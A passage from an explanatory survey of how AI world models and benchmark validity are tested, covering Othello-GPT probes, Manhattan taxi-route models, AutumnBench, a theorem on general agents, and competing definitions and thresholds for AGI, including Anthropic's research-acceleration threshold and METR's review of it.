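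| Claim | How to test it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system predicts well | Compare its predictions with what happens | Whether it relies on shortcuts that fail elsewhere |
| It holds an internal state that matches the environment | Look for the state inside the system, or check that it treats two routes to the same place alike | Whether the state affects what the system does |
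| It uses that state to act | Alter the state and see whether behaviour changes, or set new tasks in the same environment | How accurate and complete the state is |

### Predicting real experiments

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, which tests how well AI systems that generate video can predict what happens next. It uses eight-second videos of 66 real experiments, such as a ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, each filmed from three angles. A system gets a text description and either the first three seconds of a video or a single frame from the end of those three seconds, and must generate the remaining five seconds.

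Three of the four measures compare where things move, when they move and how much. They use the overlap between the real and generated videos, which is the area where both show movement divided by the area where at least one does. If movement covers 100 pixels in the real video and 80 in the generated one, and 60 of these coincide, the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5. The fourth measure compares the pixels directly.

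Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the benchmark's makers filmed each one twice and used the second take to set the standard. If the two real takes overlap by 0.8 and the generated video overlaps the first take by 0.5, the generated video scores 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take is.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the 198 test videos. They found that 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the physics being tested. The description of the ball and the duck, for example, did not indicate the ball's speed. They rewrote the descriptions, removed the unrelated movement and gave every video equal weight. The original formula divided the total overlap by the total for the repeat takes, so experiments with more repeatable results counted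 for more. If a system gets 0.4 out of a possible 0.8 on one experiment and 0.2 out of 0.2 on another, the original formula gives 0.6/1.0, or 60 per cent, while the new one averages 50 and 100 per cent to give 75 per cent.

Rädsch and colleagues compared six systems. Grok Imagine Video came first with 34.8, followed by HunyuanVideo 1.5 with 33.4 and Wan 2.2 with 32.2. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 26.5. All of them scored far below a second take, but physics is only part of the reason. Sora 2 scored just 15.7 with the original descriptions, and the researchers trace much of the improvement to less unwanted camera movement. A moving camera changes the whole picture, so a video with perfect physics could still score badly.

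Scores also vary with the test date. Sora 2 scored 40.6 with the original descriptions in October 2025 but 15.7 in April 2026. The benchmark also accepts only one outcome per experiment, so it penalises a video that shows a different but physically possible outcome.

The original paper says that only a system with a "deep understanding" of physical principles could solve Physics-IQ. That is hard to guarantee for any test of prediction. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, suggests a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

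### Finding a game board inside a network

Othello is a board game in which two players place discs on 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to continue lists of moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but its moves were nearly always legal. It could have done this by tracking the board or by relying on statistical patterns in the lists.

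*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to discovering that a bird that calls out legal moves also keeps two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches your board. To look for the equivalent of the seeds, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts what is on each square from the network's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes the moves), and found that it could recover the board.

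A powerful probe might work out part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network's activations, so simpler probes give stronger evidence. The first study needed a fairly complex probe to get good results. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a simple weighted sum of the activations is enough if the probe is trained to label squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. The network had stored the board from the point of view of whoever was about to move. A probe can therefore fail even when the network has the information, because researchers are looking for it in a different form.

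Even a perfect probe can't show that the network uses the information. To test this, researchers altered the activations to match a different board, for instance one with a disc changed from "mine" to "yours". The network's predictions then shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the stored board helps cause the predictions. In the bird example, the equivalent would be moving a seed and hearing a different call.

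Other networks have produced similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They found similar board features in all seven and could match these to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without labelled examples. The probes and interventions are good evidence that these networks track the board and use that information to choose legal moves. But the networks were trained to choose legal moves, and a stored board could be accurate enough for that task and still have serious gaps.

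### Two tests on a four-junction map

Vafa and colleagues test for such gaps without looking inside the network. Their method applies to any environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map.

Suppose a town has one street running west to east through four junctions, A, B, C and D, and every trip starts at A. Drivers can only go east from A and only west from D, but can go either way from B and C.

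The routes "east" and "east, east, west" both end at B, so a model with the right map should allow the same continuations after each. Suppose it allows "east, east" after the first route but not after the second, as if the second had ended at C. This is a compression error, because the model treats two routes to the same place as different. Checking only the next turn would miss the error, because the same turns are legal at B and C.

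The routes "east" and "east, east" end at different junctions, B and C, so the model should be able to tell them apart. The continuation "east, east" does this, because it is possible from B but runs off the end of the street from C. With up to four turns, there are two more continuations that work from B and fail from C: "east, west, east, east" and "west, east, east, east". (Longer versions of a continuation that already fails don't count.) The distinction test has two scores:

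recall = share of these true differences that the model also recognises

precision = share of the differences the model draws that are real

A model that recognises one of the three true differences has a recall of 1/3. If another model distinguishes B from C only by "east, east", which is correct, and "west", which is wrong, its precision is 1/2. Two routes to the same junction have no true differences, so the compression score for that pair is 1 if the model treats them as the same and 0 if it distinguishes them in any way.

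### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to language models they had trained on turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 junctions. They took start and end points from real taxi rides and generated the training routes between them in three ways.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds current junction | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
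|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100 per cent figures are rounded, since every model made a few errors. The first model found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. By the older tests, all three models seemed to have learned the city's layout.

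The researchers then drew the map implied by the routes each model produced. To favor the models, they used real streets wherever these could explain a route. The maps still contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers over other streets. To check whether occasional mistakes explained this, the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the random-route model made them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

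In practice, detours made the shortest-route model much less reliable. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of turns with random legal ones, the model's share of valid trips fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. The random-route model still completed 97 per cent of its trips validly when they replaced half of all turns.

That last result makes the compression score of 0.50 seem less bad. The test is strict, since a model can fail on a pair of routes by giving a single wrong continuation a probability of just over 1 per cent. A low compression score shows that a model's map has flaws, but the detours better show how much those flaws matter.

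The same tests revealed a difference between two versions of Othello-GPT that had looked similar in earlier tests. The version trained on artificial games did well on compression and distinction and coped with forced moves, while the version trained on championship games did badly on both measures and failed as soon as the researchers forced a move. In both Othello and the taxi experiment, the models with more varied training data recovered more of the underlying structure, perhaps because good players and sensible drivers rarely visit the unusual states where gaps in a model's knowledge would show.

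### Learning something new from a few examples

A model with the right map should also learn new facts about places on it easily. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turn this into a test of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the examples.

On the four-junction street, the test would give each junction a random label, 0 or 1. The model trains on the labels for a few routes and then predicts the labels for others. After repeating this many times with new random labels, testers calculate two scores. One measures how consistently the model gives the same label to routes that end at the same junction, and the other measures how well it separates routes that end at different junctions. Testers rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Both scores are necessary because a model that always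 predicts 0 would be perfectly consistent but wouldn't separate any junctions.

Vafa and colleagues ran almost exactly this test on a line of five positions. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, always predicted legal moves but scored only 0.48 for consistency and 0.68 for separation. In Othello, the models tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves, which is an efficient shortcut for a network that only had to predict legal moves.

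Their best-known experiment is about planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler could predict them accurately by treating them as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are two masses a distance *r* apart. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new orbits accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

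They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. On five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and didn't include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they replaced the transformer with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search didn't cause the wrong formulas.

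This shows that near-perfect prediction doesn't require a usable model of force. It doesn't show that the transformer had no world model, since Kepler's ellipses are also a model of the solar system. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), supports this reading. Transformers that could see a long history of positions learned a Keplerian model based on the shape of the whole orbit, while those limited to a short history learned a Newtonian one based on local forces. The original transformer also treated each coordinate as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring positions are close together, and it never fully did. The original failure therefore reflects how that transformer was trained more than what transformers can learn.

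The inductive-bias scores also need careful interpretation, because they can miss useful effects of pretraining. On Othello, the pretrained transformer had about the same consistency as an untrained network, 0.70, and lower separation, 0.62 against 0.84. Yet it learned to predict which colour had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for the untrained network.

The researchers also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 points in time and the force at ten of those points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other points were poor. The models had surely learned Newton's law from their training data, so they presumably had difficulty recognising that it applied.

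### Exploring first, then answering questions

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents WorldTest, which tests whether a system can use what it has learned about an environment. A person or an AI first explores an environment with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. They then attempt a task in a modified version of that environment. The tester scores only their behaviour, regardless of how they store what they learned.

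Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of growing plants and versions of simple games, with three tasks in each:

- In masked-frame prediction, the player sees a sequence with parts hidden and chooses the right ending from six options.
- In change detection, one rule changes partway through, and the player has to spot the first moment when this shows.
- In planning, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

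| | Overall | Prediction | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (80th percentile) | 90.2% | | | |
| Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |

The human score is higher than a typical participant's. Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues took the 80th-percentile score on each, because many participants didn't seem to be trying. If only six people solve a problem, the human score on it is still 100 per cent. The model scores should also be compared with chance. Guessing gets 17 per cent on the prediction task. On the planning task, a program that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 40 per cent of the time, more often than every model in the table except Opus 4.6.

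Exploration accounts for part of the gap. People spent about a quarter of their distinct actions on resetting the world or waiting, while every model in the original study spent less than 7 per cent. After a reset, people often repeated nearly the same moves, which is a good way to isolate the effect of one change. In 31 of the 43 worlds, Sonnet 4 never reset. In one world, it concluded that the arrow keys moved a blue square in odd directions, but in the test phase the square moved when nobody was pressing a key.

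But Sonnet 4 also saw 82.5 per cent of the rules take effect while exploring, compared with 92.5 per cent for people, and scored only 25.6 per cent. Seeing a rule take effect is evidently not enough to score well, and knowing all the rules isn't either. A program that had each world's actual code and used simple methods, such as searching up to ten moves ahead, also did worse than people on all three tasks. A low score can therefore come from poor planning or inference even when the world model is correct, and an AutumnBench score alone can't be used to distinguish this from a faulty world model.

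The scores are also old for late 2026. The newest model in the comparison is Opus 4.6, which later models have far surpassed on ARC-AGI-3. Both benchmarks test much the same skill, exploring an unfamiliar grid world, so newer models would probably do far better on AutumnBench too.

### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, however its makers built it. They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. This definition is stricter than the one used in the Othello probes, which covers the current board but not the rules that change it.

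The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, with at least two actions and rules that never change. The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps in sequence, including either-or goals such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report it". On each goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate every transition probability, with an error of at most

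√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

The method is to offer the agent choices that reveal what it expects. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can aim for the door to open on at most *k* of 50 presses or on more than *k*, and its first action must show which goal it has chosen. A competent agent picks the likelier one. If its choice switches when *k* reaches about 35, the door opens on roughly 70 per cent of presses.

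For a transition with a probability of 0.5, an ideal agent that can handle goals of 51 steps must have a model that estimates this probability to within √(0.5/50) = 0.1. If the agent falls 20 per cent short of the best possible success rate, the limit only rises to about 0.11. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With a probability of 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability, so a capable agent might know almost nothing about how likely a rare accident is.

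This does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern only the result of their next action. Such an agent can behave perfectly without its choices putting any useful limit on the probabilities. It needs to know that the red button works more often than the blue one, but that could be true whether the red button works 90 per cent of the time or 5 per cent.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely on some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. But the theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain enough information to recover a model, and they say explicitly that it doesn't show the agent uses a model to plan. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, which is rarely true outside simple games.

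The taxi models are consistent with the theorem. They gave excellent directions despite having an incoherent map, but most failed as soon as a detour took them off familiar routes, so they weren't competent over the range of goals that the theorem requires. Applying the theorem to a real system means first showing that the system is competent over that range, which is as hard as testing for generality in any other way.

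### What GPT-6 Astra's notes show

When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3, it recorded each game's rules and state in a shorthand it made up as it went along. In one of ARC Prize's examples, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records where the player is, that it is carrying nothing and which way it faces. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in order. ARC Prize calls these notes compact symbolic world models.

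If the notes count as part of the system, they are most directly evidence for the claim about internal state. They record objects, positions and rules, and comparing them with the game is much easier than reading a network's activations. They don't show that the network itself stores the game in the same form.

A model's descriptions of a rule are weaker evidence that it can predict, because it can describe the rule correctly after the fact without being able to say what will happen next. The programs that Astra wrote in the PRO-LONG harness are better evidence, since one of them checked its predictions against the game.

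Whether Astra used the notes is a separate question, because a model can play successfully even when its written theory is wrong. In an earlier analysis, ARC Prize found that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had completed the first level of a game in 37 actions with the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the next level required the real rule, and the model never recovered. Astra succeeded on nearly every level with the Provider Adapter, so lucky misunderstandings are unlikely to explain its overall result.

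Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries over only written notes. This is some evidence that the notes helped, though some levels may be solvable from the current picture alone. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter, but that harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning, so the higher score can't be credited to the notes.

A more direct test would copy the Othello interventions. Testers could change one entry in Astra's notes, such as the player's position or the effect of a button, and let it continue playing. If its next moves suited the false entry, the notes would be guiding its play. If it noticed that the entry conflicted with the screen and corrected it, that would be evidence that it also checks its model against the game.

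## Checking whether a score supports the claim

Editing GPT-6 Astra's notes would test one explanation of its ARC-AGI-3 scores. To claim that a score shows a model is, for example, "adaptable", researchers need more general evidence, which comes from four kinds of check.

| Check | What testers do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Compare the tasks with everything the word is supposed to mean | A test of adaptability in which the rules never change partway through |
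| Agreement | Compare the scores with those from tests of the same property and of different ones | A test of social bias that ranks models much as reasoning tests do |
| Prediction | See whether the score forecasts results outside the test | High marks for planning puzzles from a system that can't manage a project |
| Stability | Repeat the test after changes that shouldn't matter | A score that drops when the answer options change places |

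Psychologists call the two parts of the agreement check convergent and discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example that if MATH, FrontierMath and the AIME exam all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together.

Chance errors limit how strongly two tests can correlate. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the tests' reliabilities (how well each correlates with a repeat of itself), the highest correlation to expect between the tests is √(*r*₁ × *r*₂). With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the limit is about 0.75, so an observed correlation of 0.6 indicates closer agreement than it would if the limit were 1.

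An average score can hide inconsistent answers. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of questions right in their original wording and 80 per cent right after someone rephrases them, but only 65 per cent right both times. The model then got 15 per cent right only in the original wording and another 15 per cent right only when rephrased, so its success depended on the wording for 30 per cent of the questions.

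### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how often the makers of language-model benchmarks do such checks. They searched 46,114 papers from major conferences between 2018 and 2024, used keywords and an AI model to narrow them down to 445, and had 29 experts review those.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
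| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Picks at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Uses error estimates or statistical tests to compare scores | 16.0% |
| Offers some evidence of validity | 53.4% |
| Compares itself with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Includes a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Makes a comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

The reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41 per cent of all benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. The 53.4 per cent for evidence of validity is also generous, because it includes papers that only suggested their design was closer to what users want.

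Reusing old material is a common cause of poor coverage. The AIME is a school mathematics contest taken without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate because the reviewers sometimes disagreed. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524, where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. The review stops at 2024, and newer benchmarks may be better.

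### Benchmarks that share a label

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the agreement check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. They then left out four benchmarks because the best and middling models scored almost the same, and another four because formatting problems had distorted the rankings.

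Two benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge as when both tested reasoning. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also predicted individual answers they had set aside, using either one estimated ability per model or a separate ability for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge. The improvement was 0.062 when one tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, so the method can detect a real difference.

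Desai and colleagues' result means that a high score on one of these reasoning benchmarks is weak evidence for any claim specifically about reasoning. It doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. Stronger models do better on nearly everything, which produces the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found, and Desai and colleagues didn't control for it.

Benchmarks with the same format (multiple choice, exact answers or free answers graded by an AI) tended to give similar results. Sharing a format had twice as strong an effect as measuring the same concept.

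BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might say John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlate more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so a model that only got better at reasoning could look less biased.

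### Should tests measure breadth instead of intelligence?

Dhar and colleagues argue that tests of "intelligence", such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, fail the prediction check. They compare models' ARC-AGI scores with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and with their scores for answering science questions, extracting names from text and solving programming problems. A model that does better on ARC-AGI doesn't always do better on the other measures. They conclude that evaluators should drop the idea of a hidden trait and measure how well a model does across a broad range of tasks.

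They argue that scores on many tasks may correlate because the tasks require overlapping skills, in which case intelligence adds nothing to the explanation. They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One optimises for average performance over all three sports, one for only the first two, and one for a general "athletic intelligence". The first engineer can succeed without assuming that athletic intelligence exists.

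Their evidence is a pair of charts, and one test can predict another well even when the two rank models differently. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, two pairs have swapped places, but the rank correlation is still 0.8.

Later results are mixed. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks with different labels rank models similarly, which suggests that a score on one test usually carries information about others. However, they compared benchmarks with each other, not with practical work. Zhou and colleagues' ability profiles also predicted models' answers on unfamiliar kinds of tasks better than rival methods did, which is evidence against the view that measuring abilities adds nothing.

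However, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 both scored above 97 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with their memory features on, yet Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. With the plainer Standard harness, Fable 5.2 also scored well above GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Two models are too few to establish a correlation. Comparing older models with newer ones wouldn't settle the question, because scores on both benchmarks have risen over time and would correlate even if neither caused or predicted the other.

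Dhar and colleagues also claim that breadth is easier to measure accurately. According to their theorem, testing a model on *n* tasks with *m* questions each reduces the error to the order of √(1/(*nm*)). An earlier step of the proof includes the error from testing only a sample of tasks, but the final formula leaves it out. If a model's accuracy varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over a sample of 10 tasks has a standard error of 0.2/√10, or about 0.06, however many questions each task has. With 1,000 questions per task, their formula gives about 0.01. A claim about breadth therefore needs many different tasks, and extra questions on the same ones do little to support it.

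Reporting breadth is good practice whether or not intelligence tests predict anything, but evaluators still have to agree on the tasks and their weights.

### A forecasting question tied to a defunct prize

Even a valid test leaves room for argument if nobody has fixed in advance what result would count. Forecasting sites have to do this, because they can't score a prediction without a rule for settling it. On Metaculus, the question of when the first "weakly general" AI will appear requires one system that can do all of the following:

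- reliably pass the kind of Turing test that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal, by convincing judges in a text chat that it is human
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages
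- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The Metaculus question is still open. Its median forecast is 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029.

The site's administrators decide when a system has met the conditions for weakly general AI. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so they would have to decide whether some other test was equivalent. The prize's last contest, in 2019, didn't use judges in the usual way. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), was resolved as "Ambiguous".

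A Turing test also rewards the wrong things. Contestants for the Loebner Prize gained from imitating human typing errors, and a judge today could expose most commercial models by asking for something their makers trained them to refuse. A system could therefore fail because it is too polite or too accurate. The pass mark also matters. In a related forecasting question about a longer test with five human participants, the AI passes even if half of the judges correctly identify it, as long as the other half pick a human.

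Current models can do much harder mathematics than the SAT requires. The question may still be open partly because nobody has much reason to train a model to pass for human and then have it play a 1984 video game. If so, a system could meet the question's conditions years after gaining the abilities the question was meant to detect.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract

Under the partnership OpenAI and Microsoft began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the definition of AGI had financial consequences. Willison (2026) follows the clause through its later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

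The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, based on "most economically valuable work", is too vague for a contract. According to a 2024 report in The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI instead as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for the early investors. Accountants could apply this test, but it measures profit rather than capability. A very profitable advertising tool could therefore pass, and a highly capable system might not if OpenAI gave it away for free.

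In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from an early declaration. OpenAI still controlled when to ask the panel, and the companies didn't say in the announcement what test the experts would apply.

The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and process were unchanged. In April, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence until 2032. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take this to mean that the AGI clause is gone. The companies thus solved their contractual problem without using the clause to decide whether anyone had built AGI.

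### Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes a test whose task stays secret until the test begins. The test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge then designs several days of work. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, have it take calls and give it feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

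Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, thinks companies that promise AGI within a few quarters usually define it by a much lower standard. He also argues that developers tune their models to any published set of questions, at least indirectly. A test in which a judge can invent any job is harder to prepare for, and including several days of training and feedback lets it measure learning, which most exams leave out.

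This freedom also gives the judge a lot of influence over the result. One judge might choose data entry and another running a product launch, so two systems' results wouldn't be comparable. A single job is also a very small sample. A system that could do 60 per cent of remote jobs would pass on one randomly chosen job 60 per cent of the time, but would pass ten in a row only 0.6 per cent of the time. Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, so a test that matched his intent would need many judges, many jobs and a rule for how many failures to allow.

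### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in computing power.

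Anthropic set this threshold and decides when it has been met. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

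The review was part of a larger assessment, for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They concluded that since October 2025 its models had probably been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these estimates:

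| Analysis | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

These figures can't establish whether the acceleration is above or below two. Someone who wanted to show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, or that it hadn't, could find a defensible method for either. The comparison period also differs from the policy's. If AI was already helping in 2025, METR's earlier rate is too high and the true acceleration is larger. But the policy uses the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher than METR's average over 19 months.

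The index has its own validity problem, because the policy is about overall progress and the index covers only tasks that a benchmark can score. Its units are also arbitrary. Changing them wouldn't affect a ratio of two rates, but stretching the upper part of the scale would make recent progress look faster without any change in the models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the total rate is 1.9 times the old rate, AI's share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. Whether that meets the threshold depends on if AI has to account for the whole doubling or only most of it.

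Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Some of the acceleration also shows up only in unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that public models alone are compatible with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. An outside reviewer with access is still much better than none. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with sample size and wording problems.

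Anthropic has since said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't contribute to its report, thinks the company has already crossed it. If the purpose is to warn people that AI is greatly speeding up AI research, the difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters.

The choice of what to double matters far more. Cotra estimates that to double overall progress, better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power hasn't sped up. If finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, the labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. A threshold of twice the researchers'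 output would therefore have given a much earlier warning than a threshold of twice the overall progress.

### One claim under six definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) presents DAF-AGI, a procedure for comparing definitions of AGI. The paper applies different kinds of definition to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence is from 2024 and 2025.

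| Kind of definition | Example | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Better than people at most cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Economic | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers |
| Levels of capability | Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* | No |
| Psychological test battery | Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | No |
| Skill acquisition | Chollet's learning efficiency | No |
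| Deflationary | The term is too empty to test | No verdict |

DAF-AGI also rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria: whether people can test it, and whether it requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies a standard of comparison, and keeps the same meaning over time. The performance definition, the only one that supports the claim, rates low on breadth, autonomy and the standard of comparison. It doesn't specify which people or which tasks, so whoever makes the claim can choose them. The definition in OpenAI's charter rates partial on all five.

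A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can challenge it and who can change it. An audit of Anthropic's threshold would show that the company fills most of these roles and that METR provides a partial outside check. A stake in the verdict doesn't make a definition wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone else certify the verdict.

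Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so other people might give different scores. But the disagreement in the table doesn't depend much on those scores, since the definitions measure different things.

### Moving the goalposts or correcting the test

Some of the verdicts may already be out of date. The paper's evidence on skill acquisition includes the best 2025 competition score on ARC-AGI-2. Newer models have far surpassed that score, and ARC Prize has moved on to harder tests.

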